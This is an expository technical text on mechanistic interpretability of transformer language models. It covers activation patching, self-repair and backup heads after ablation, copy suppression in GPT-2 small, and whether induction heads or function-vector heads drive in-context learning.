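For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 0$, the answer is 15. The formula suggests calculating $B^D$, dividing $N$ by it, rounding down, and then taking the remainder after dividing by $B$. At the token that holds $D$, probes could read $B^D$ almost perfectly and $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 0.96. These results suggest but don't establish that the model calculates the quotient at that token and sends it to the output.

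To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the $D$ token, but left the residual stream at that token unchanged. The replacements came from a donor prompt with a different answer. If the route carried the quotient, changing $N$, $B$ or $D$ in the donor should have changed the output.

| What differs in the donor prompt | Gives the original answer | Gives the donor's answer |
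|---|---|---|
| Only $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| Only $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The route therefore carries information about which digit the prompt asks for to the output positions, but nothing about the other two numbers that affects the answer. The quotient is present at the $D$ token, but the output does not get it from there. Probes could read some of these quantities even in untrained networks, so a successful probe may be weak evidence of what a model has learned to use.

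Replacing the keys and values in only the most sensitive layer gave the donor's answer 67.63% of the time, so the information about $D$ arrives through more than one layer. These experiments changed all the heads in a layer together, so they don't identify individual heads. They also don't show how the output positions combine the three numbers, and the model might still do the division at those positions.

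Wang and colleagues used the same strategy of varying one feature at a time to study what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The signal could identify the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (where the first "John" appeared). They replaced the four heads' outputs with those from prompts that preserved, removed or reversed each kind of information, and measured the logit difference.

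| Information about the name | Position preserved | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter, and position matters more. Let $p$ be 1 when the position is preserved and −1 when it is reversed, and let $t$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Then $2.31p + 0.99t$ approximates all six results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference.

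The position information comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing this information in these heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of changing the S-inhibition heads' outputs, while changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8%.

This does not show how the vector encodes a position. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences with a longer opening, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. They concluded that the heads do not transmit the absolute position of the first "John", and they expect that the heads mostly transmit its distance from the second. But "John" is also still the second name in the longer sentences, so the heads could be transmitting the order of the names instead. Adding words between the two mentions of "John" could test this, because it would change the distance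 but not the order.

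## Compensation by other heads after an ablation

Path-patching a head's connection to the logits holds all later heads fixed, whereas ablating the head lets their outputs change. Inferring a head's function from the damage caused by ablation therefore assumes that the rest of the model behaves as before, which is often false. In an effect researchers call self-repair, later components may add more to the right answer once a head is gone, or subtract less from it, so support for that answer falls by less than the head was contributing.

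### Measuring the repair

The usual definition compares two changes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablate a head and record how much the right token's logit changes, then subtract the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Other parts of the model therefore compensated for three fifths of the head's direct contribution.

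The result can also be negative. If the logit falls by 0.8 when the head was adding only 0.5, later components must have depended on the head's output and now work worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. A single ablation can cause both repair and breakage, and the formula gives only their net effect, so a self-repair of zero does not prove that nothing downstream changed.

The definition is also of little use for heads that affect the output through other heads. An S-inhibition head writes almost nothing directly into the logits, so the model has little direct contribution to restore. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their study.

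### Whole layers and single heads

Wang and colleagues had already found backup name movers in GPT-2 small, and suggested that dropout might explain them. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training, which would favour networks with backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would have a similar effect.

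*The Hydra Effect* used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It replaced the output of one whole attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the model's preferred token before and after. In the paper's examples, the attention at layer 20 contributed substantially more after an earlier attention layer was ablated. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the same token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

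For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct contribution removed explained 92% of the variation in the response, but nearly all of that response came from the MLPs. Most of the compensation at that depth was therefore due to the MLPs opposing the logit less, and new heads contributed little.

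Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads rather than whole layers, using ordinary text and models of up to 7 billion parameters from several families. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had a sizeable direct contribution that was not clearly related to the loss when they ablated it.

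### Normalisation and erasure

Some of the repair involves no head or MLP at all, because the final normalisation scales up what remains whenever an ablation shortens the residual stream. Ablating a head usually does shorten it, since the head's output tends to point the same way as what other components have written. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. For a head with nothing after it but this normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

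$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

A small change in length can matter because it rescales the whole logit. If $S/S'$ is 1.02 and the correct token's logit is 10 higher than another's, the rescaling alone adds 0.2 to the difference. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

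Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for about 30% of self-repair, but they calculated this figure by dividing by the head's direct contribution, not by the repair. They also capped the share for each token between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped averages were too extreme to interpret. They describe the result as directional, which seems right. It shows that normalisation matters, but it doesn't justify subtracting 30% from a measured repair.

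Individual neurons account for another part. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron reads the result and subtracts $0.7x$, a behaviour called erasure. Ablating the head also removes the input that caused the neuron to subtract, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By the definition above, $0.7x$ has been repaired, even though the neuron has only stopped cancelling part of the head's contribution and has not replaced it.

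When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the strongest repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP restored at least 10% of the head's direct contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

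### Removing the name movers

Compensation can be studied in more detail for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, because the heads involved are known. When Gong and colleagues set the outputs of all three name movers to zero, the model's average lead for the right name fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. The table gives the direct contributions to the lead before and after the ablation.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
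|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| All heads | 2.313 | 2.072 | −0.241 |
| Logit difference | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The name movers had been contributing 2.519, so the rest of the model compensated for 89% of their contribution. A researcher who looked only at the drop of 0.28 would badly underestimate how much they contributed.

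The backup heads tripled their contribution, but they account for slightly less than half of the compensation from heads. The rest came from the other 133 heads, whose combined contribution went from negative to positive. Rescaling can't explain that change, because dividing by a different positive number never changes a sign. The 133 include the two negative name movers, so weaker opposition from those two probably explains much of the change. Gong and colleagues do not break the figure down by head.

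To show that the backups were supporting the answer, Gong and colleagues removed them together with the name movers. The damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. In a second test, they removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups could not respond. The lead fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.113 that the backups had gained. Perhaps other components compensated for some of the loss, or perhaps part of the gain was rescaling.

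### A score for heads that become important

Those experiments relied on a list of backups that Wang and colleagues had already found. For most behaviours nobody has such a list, so Gong and colleagues devised conditional co-ablation, a way to search for backups. The researcher starts with a set $S$ of known heads and tests which other heads matter more once $S$ is ablated.

Let $z_M$ be the model's logits when the heads in set $M$ are missing. The effect of removing head $u$ is $\delta_u = z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}$ in the intact model, and $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$ when $S$ has gone already. Each is a list with one number per token in the vocabulary. The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

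$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Shifting all the logits equally does not affect it, and computing it does not require knowing the right answer. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

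If a head opposes the answer in the intact model but stops opposing it after the ablation, its effect shrinks, so its conditional co-ablation score will normally be negative. The method therefore tends to rank such heads below heads whose effect grows, even though both kinds compensate.

### Interactions among several heads

With three or more heads, there can be interactions that no pair reveals. Gong and colleagues separate interactions of every size with a standard formula. For a set of heads $T$, writing $\delta_A$ for the joint effect of removing every head in $A$, the interaction is

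$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\,\delta_A$$

For two heads this gives $\delta_{\{u,v\}} - \delta_u - \delta_v$, the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages. It has the same form as the four-run interaction between a head and the rest of the model, but the opposite sign, because it measures losses. For three heads, the formula also subtracts the pairwise interactions.

An invented example shows why the higher terms can matter. Suppose two name movers and one backup can each produce a lead of 2 alone, and having more than one of them adds nothing. Removing any one or two of these heads has no effect, but removing all three reduces the lead by 2. Every single effect and every pairwise interaction is therefore zero, and the three-way interaction is 2, so testing heads in pairs would not find the backup.

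Removing the whole set $S$ first avoids this problem. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the removed heads:

$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}}$$

In the example, removing both name movers raises the backup's effect from 0 to 2. The experimenter can measure this total without measuring each term, but terms with opposite signs can cancel. In GPT-2 small, testing the 141 remaining heads this way takes 283 evaluations, while testing every pair of a remaining head and a name mover takes 567. The pairwise version found the backups almost as well, so higher-order interactions seem to add little in this circuit.

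### What intact-model scores can miss

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are invisible to ordinary scores. Let $q$ be 1 when the known heads are present and 0 when they are not, and let $a_b$ be the activation of a possible backup, normally 1. The model's logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the push towards the right answer. In the intact model $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and its gradient is zero. A completely irrelevant head with the same activation gives exactly the same readings. Once the known heads are gone, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$, so the model now depends entirely on the backup.

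The proof shows that scores based on a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect can fail, but real backups may be easier to detect. Gong and colleagues measured how well several scores separated the eight known backups from the other 133 candidates. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other candidates, so guessing gives 0.5.

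| Score | Needs the name movers removed? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score on the intact model | No | 0.665 |
| Effect after the name movers are gone | Yes | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 |
| Correlation of output size with the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
| Attention from the last position to the right name | No | 0.96 |

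Most of the result comes from comparing the two conditions, since taking the same difference with gradients instead of ablations gave an AUC of 0.938. The result also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. With those sets, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

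However, the bottom rows of the table show that these backup heads can be found without ablating anything. They attend to the right name, and their outputs grow and shrink with the name movers' outputs. Finding them by attention works only because researchers already know what a name mover does, but finding them by correlation requires only a list of the name movers, which conditional co-ablation also requires.

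A high AUC can also overstate a method's accuracy when only 8 of 141 candidates are correct. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads are known backups, and the other four may be undocumented backups or mistakes. Holding these eight heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers lowered the lead by 0.90, so as a group they contribute to the repair. Doing the same with the eight heads chosen by correlation lowered it by 1.97. Gong and colleagues do not accept this as proof that correlation chose better, because freezing heads with other important functions can also lower the lead.

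The labels are somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build a second list of five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on these heads, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five were already known backups.

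Evidence from other behaviours is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the score agreed in direction with the measured repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight larger models, Gong and colleagues used the score to choose induction heads that would complete a partial circuit. The chosen heads did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next most obvious induction heads in only five.

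### Compensation without a backup

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components respond to an earlier one all the time, in proportion to its signal, and that an ablation only changes the strength of that signal. In their account, no head waits until it is needed, although the word "backup" suggests that one does.

Testing this requires more than two settings. An ablation compares a component that is present with one that is absent, and a switch and a smooth response can look identical at those two points. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the signal continuously. They use pairs of statements that differ in one fact, one true and one false, and ask a model for a verdict. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, they set it to

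$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a' - a)$$

The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its partner's value, and at $\lambda = 0$ its value is halfway between the two and no longer distinguishes true from false.

Every replacement value for a neuron corresponds to a dose. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0 for both. Setting it to zero on the true statement moves it well past its value on the false one and gives a dose of −2. If the two activations are 3 and 2.5, zero ablation on the true statement gives a dose of −11. Zero ablation can therefore change the signal by very different amounts. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that such uncontrolled doses contribute to the variation between earlier studies.

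They applied this to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, they identified one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry between 53% and 57% of the verdict. They then held the core at various doses and measured the contribution of later units, by replacing each unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how much the verdict weakened. Between doses of −1 and 1, a straight line described most units:

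$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the correct verdicts in the intact model and +1.1 when the core took its partner's value.

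Of 81 units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of the unit's range. They note that this shows the response is smooth but doesn't rule out smooth curves other than a straight line. Beyond −1 the response levels off, so the straight line fails for the larger doses that zero ablation can produce. The match between the core's output direction and the directions each unit reads partly predicted the size of the unit's slope, which is hard to explain if the slopes are an accident of the experiment.

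These results all come from one kind of question, with the answer read at one position. Most of the units are MLP neurons, and the rest are parts of attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general.

### The same heads under both accounts

Ahmad and colleagues also ran a small test on whole heads, using indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They gradually replaced the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 with those from a sentence with the names swapped, and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour that Wang and colleagues reported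 is the release of a response that was already active.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. Of the eight documented backups, four follow the law. Two cannot respond to 9.6 and 9.9 because they are in the same layer, and the slopes of the other two, 10.1 and 10.6, were indistinguishable from zero. Yet Gong and colleagues use 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. With different reference values, Ahmad and colleagues found that all ten heads followed the law, so the result for 10.6 may depend on how it was measured.

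The two accounts contradict each other less than their vocabulary suggests. In the formula from Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup contributes $(1-q)\,w$. If $q$ falls gradually from 1 to 0, this contribution rises linearly from 0 to $w$. Their perfectly dormant backup is therefore also a perfect counterweight, because it contributes nothing in the intact model but responds in fixed proportion to any fall in $q$.

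The remaining dispute is empirical and concerns the shape of that response. Gong and colleagues collected some of the relevant evidence when they weakened the name movers in steps and measured the average loss from also ablating one backup head.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
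| 100% | 0.104 |

The increase is almost perfectly even, which favours a proportional response over one that switches on at a threshold. But the increase is an average over eight heads and many prompts, and several responses that switch on at different thresholds could produce the same gradual increase.

The top row counts against part of the rival account. Ablating a backup head in the intact model slightly lowers the lead, so these heads already support the right answer on average. "Release of opposition" fits the response of head 10.7, which lowers the lead, but not the response of heads that already support the right answer weakly and support it more strongly after the ablation.

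Normalisation contributes to self-repair but does not create the backups, and the findings on it also conflict less than they seem to. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But Ahmad and colleagues exchanged activations, which need not shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting a head's output usually does. They accept that normalisation has to be controlled for in deletions. Gong and colleagues did delete heads, and when they fixed every normalisation factor at its normal value, the backups kept 81% of their growth. The other heads' scores fell, so the AUC rose to 0.983.

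### Evidence that would separate them

Exchanging names and deleting outputs also differ in a way that could matter more. Deletion removes everything a name mover writes to the stream, whereas an output halfway between its values for two names keeps whatever the head writes for both. If a backup head responds to the absence of any name, an experiment that only exchanges names might never activate it.

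Rushing and Nanda suggest that early heads may perform a task and then leave a signal that it is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. They observed the supposed backup name movers moving names on ordinary text, and also on the task itself when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, a "backup" head is an ordinary head that comes after others that do the same task. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium whose contribution falls in proportion to how much of its own output is added to its input, so a signal that a task is done could act gradually.

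The slopes suggest that the shared part may matter. For the six backups that name movers 9.6 and 9.9 can reach, the slopes sum to about −0.26, so neutralising the two name movers should raise these backups' contribution by about 0.26. Deleting all three name movers raised the eight backups' direct contribution by 1.113. The two figures measure different things and come from different interventions, so the gap is only weak evidence.

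A better test would use two series of runs, with normalisation fixed throughout. The first would weaken only the part of the name movers' output that distinguishes the names, and the second only the part that is the same for both. The researcher would then plot each backup head's contribution separately for each prompt. A contribution that stayed flat and then jumped would support a switch. A straight line in both series would support a standing response. A straight line in the first series and a jump in the second would mean that each account describes part of what happens.

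### Readings of a small effect

On both accounts, a head can be important even if ablating it has little effect. If the replacement and the metric are sound, removing a head alone could still have little effect for at least five reasons.

| Explanation | Direct contribution in the intact model | What a further experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| The head does little for this behaviour | Near zero | Its effect stays small whichever other heads are removed |
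| Later heads take over its work | Large | Their contributions grow, and removing them too causes a much greater loss |
| Later components were cancelling its work | Large | They oppose the answer in the intact model and do so less after the ablation |
| Normalisation amplifies what remains | Large | The effect grows when the normalisation factor is fixed |
| The head is itself a backup | Small | Its effect grows once the heads it supports are gone |

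Several of these can be true at once, as they are for the name movers, but they have different implications for the head's importance. If later heads take over, the ablated head was doing useful work that others could also do. If later components were cancelling its output, its net contribution was already small, and the small ablation effect measures it accurately.

Rushing and Nanda think that circuit analysis can often still work despite this compensation, because a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that even a reduced effect stands out. Their argument is less reassuring when the model compensates for 89% of the loss. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor constant, or using path patching to test one connection at a time.

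Path patching is especially useful for heads that affect the output mainly through other heads. Such a head has almost no direct contribution to compare with its ablation effect, so if later heads compensate for its removal, it would look irrelevant in the table's first two columns. A large effect through one connection and a small effect for the whole head would together show that something else is compensating.

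## Heads whose effect does not settle their role

Compensation can make an important head look irrelevant, but researchers can also misjudge the function of a head whose effect is easy to measure, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. This head lowers Mary's logit in the running sentence and ranks last among the model's 144 heads under both noising and denoising, so anyone who labelled heads by their effect on this task would call it harmful. A similar gap between effect and function appears in research on how models learn from examples in a prompt, where researchers have disagreed about which of two kinds of head is responsible.

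### What head 10.7 does

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on ordinary web text instead of a single task. In their account it works in three steps, which the phrase "All's fair in love and" illustrates:

1. Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared.
2. At "and", the head attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for the right word, "war".

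In the running sentence, the name movers carry out the first step by predicting "Mary". Head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers the name's logit. To test this link, McDougall and colleagues took the name movers' input to the negative name movers and replaced it with the corresponding input from a sentence with three unrelated names. Head 10.7 then gave "Mary" only 0.08 more attention than the first "John", and for the other negative name mover, 11.10, the difference almost vanished.

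The weights support both halves of the mechanism. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated how every logit would change if the head attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions are words such as "of" and "the", for which one occurrence hardly raises the chance of another.

One test of where the head attends used the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query and each token's representation after the first MLP as a key. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the query matched the predicted token's own key better than any other. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token in the text instead of a prediction. This suggests that the head does more than match similar vectors, which could have explained the result because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to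 embed tokens and to predict them.

### Removing everything except the mechanism

To test the whole account, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how much of its effect survived. The head's output at position $i$ is a sum of terms $A_{ij}W_{OV}x_j$, one for each position it attends to. The ablation treats these terms in two stages:

1. Rank the tokens in the text by how strongly the residual stream at position $i$ already predicts each of them as the next token. Keep the terms from the top 5% and replace the others with averages.
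2. From each term that remains, keep only the part that lies along its own token's unembedding vector, and only if that part lowers the token's logit.

In the example, the head can still use "love" to suppress "love" and can do almost nothing else. The share of the effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

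where $\overline{D}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions. Both ablations change only the head's direct contribution to the logits, which is where most of its effect on the loss comes from. The result was 76.9%. The first stage alone preserved 95.2% of the effect and the second alone preserved 81.1%, so the restriction on what the head may write accounts for most of the shortfall.

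The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. The share was 82% for the average change in the model's loss, but 45% for the average absolute change. The absolute change is a stricter test of whether the mechanism reproduces the head's effect word by word, because increases in loss on some words cannot cancel decreases on others. McDougall and colleagues also applied versions of the procedure to the other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but many others kept more than half of their effect. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head suppresses copies, and 76.9% is less impressive than if unrelated heads scored near zero.

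### What "harmful" means for this head

On this account, the head lowers the right answer's score in the running task because it suppresses copying, and the right answer there is a name that appears earlier in the sentence. Across all text, copying is often wrong, and the head lowers the model's average loss.

A head can even hurt most predictions and still improve the model. Suppose earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 90%, but it is the next word only 60% of the time. A suppressing head lowers the probability to 60%, and the rest goes to whichever other word is correct. The table gives the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct word's probability.

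| | Copy is right (60% of cases) | Copy is wrong (40% of cases) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the head | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| With the head | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The copy is right in every case of indirect object identification, so more prompts from that task would never reveal the benefit. The real head, 10.7, shows a similar mixture. It lowers the loss on some words and raises it on almost as many, and most heads in the last three layers do direct harm on more than a quarter of words. Removing 10.7's direct contribution changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall, which gives some support to Wang and colleagues' speculation that negative name movers help the model hedge.

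"Harmful" therefore accurately describes the head's effect on these prompts, but not its function. A head can have a negative effect on one task and still play a useful general role, such as copy suppression, which can be defined precisely.

### What remains open about copy suppression

The account is weakest on what attracts the head's attention. McDougall and colleagues recalculated its attention using only the part of the residual stream that lies along each token's unembedding vector, which preserved 25% of the head's effect. The figure rose to 61% after they allowed for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. Something else in the stream, which they could not identify, also affects where the head attends. They found that the name movers write much of this unexplained part, so the evidence that the name movers influence 10.7 is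 stronger than the evidence about what information they pass to it.

The mechanism also does not explain why training produced the head. It might have formed to reduce overconfidence, to correct naive copying by earlier heads, or to offset the tendency to repeat the current token that arises when a model uses one matrix for both embedding and prediction. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in those models.

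### Two explanations of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a capable model continues with "slow".

The earlier explanation was induction heads. When a token recurs, they attend to the token that followed it last time and raise that token's logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that they play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying or in tiny models. But "slow" isn't in the prompt above, so an induction head couldn't produce it by literal copying and would have to match something more abstract than a repeated token.

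Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, proposed a different explanation, in which a few heads write a vector that represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". They find these heads with a form of activation patching:

1. Take many prompts that demonstrate task $t$ correctly, and average head $h$'s output at the last token. Call the average $\bar a_h^t$.
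2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Call such a prompt $\tilde p$.
3. Run the model on $\tilde p$ with the head's output fixed at $\bar a_h^t$, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises.

The average over tasks and prompts is the head's average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\tilde p}\Big[P(y \mid \tilde p;\; h \leftarrow \bar a_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)\Big]$$

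This is a denoising experiment, except that the inserted value is an average over prompts. Averaging removes most of what the head writes about any particular query and keeps what the prompts share, which is mainly the task. Like other denoising experiments, it may miss heads that are useful only in combination.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest average indirect effect and summed their average outputs for a task to get what they call a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised average accuracy on six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8% when the examples had shuffled answers, and from 5.5% to 57.5% when there were no examples. Adding the antonym vector also often made GPT-J give a word's opposite in ordinary sentences that called for its meaning.

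### Ablating both kinds of head

The two groups could be the same heads under different names. The ten heads in GPT-J attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, although some of them don't behave like induction heads on other repeated text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two groups in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

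Each head has two scores. The induction score is measured on a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by a repeat of the sequence. It is how much attention the head pays, from each token in the repeat, to the token that came next the first time. The function-vector score is the average indirect effect. In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by one score did not overlap with the top 2% by the other, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are related, since in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

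This correlation can make ablating many heads misleading, because removing the top 10% of heads by induction score would also remove a good part of the top 2% by function-vector score. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second series of ablations in which they never removed the top 2% of heads by the other score. They replaced the outputs of between 1% and 20% of heads with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks that had not contributed to the function-vector scores, with ten examples per prompt.

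Without this protection, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it even more. With the protection, removing induction heads did only about as much damage as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still did serious damage. Earlier researchers had probably credited induction heads with some effects that came from heads that scored high on both measures.

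The result reverses when in-context learning is measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and measured it on 10,000 texts.

| Measure | Models | More damaging to remove, with the rival group protected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from ten examples | Over 1 billion parameters | Function-vector heads; induction heads resemble random heads |
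| Accuracy from ten examples | Smallest, 70 million | Neither; the effects are similar |
| Token-loss difference | Over 345 million | Induction heads, by a margin that narrows with size |
| Token-loss difference | Below 160 million | Neither; both resemble random heads |

The token-loss difference does not measure damage that is the same early and late in a text. If a model's loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4. An ablation that adds 0.3 to both losses does not change the difference, but one that adds 0.2 to the later loss alone halves it, despite doing less damage overall.

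The way Yin and Steinhardt selected heads favours function-vector heads in the comparison. They chose these heads for their effect on the right answer in prompts with examples, then tested the effect of removing them on the same sort of prompt, whereas they chose induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Testing on new tasks avoids rewarding heads that help with only one task, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The finding that induction heads matter little beyond chance is more informative, because Yin and Steinhardt did not use accuracy to select them.

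### Later replications and complications

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated these ablations at the 3-billion-parameter scale in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They compared an ordinary model, one that grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one that runs the same block of layers twice. The split between the two measures appeared in all three. At the higher ablation fractions, removing induction heads damaged the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. The importance of a type of head can therefore depend on how the model was built, even with the same training data.

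They also recorded the damage at each position in the text. Past the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads hurt late predictions more than removing induction heads did, but reduced the token-loss difference less. So in that model, induction heads score higher on this measure because it subtracts the early damage.

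The strongest recent evidence that induction heads matter comes from tasks closer to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used synthetic token sequences and zeroed every induction head. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped sharply but stayed above chance in one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of random heads made little difference. This control cannot rule out that some of the induction heads also had high function-vector scores. Still, the result fits a simpler reading, in which tasks that require pattern matching depend on induction heads and tasks that require a mapping between words depend on function-vector heads.

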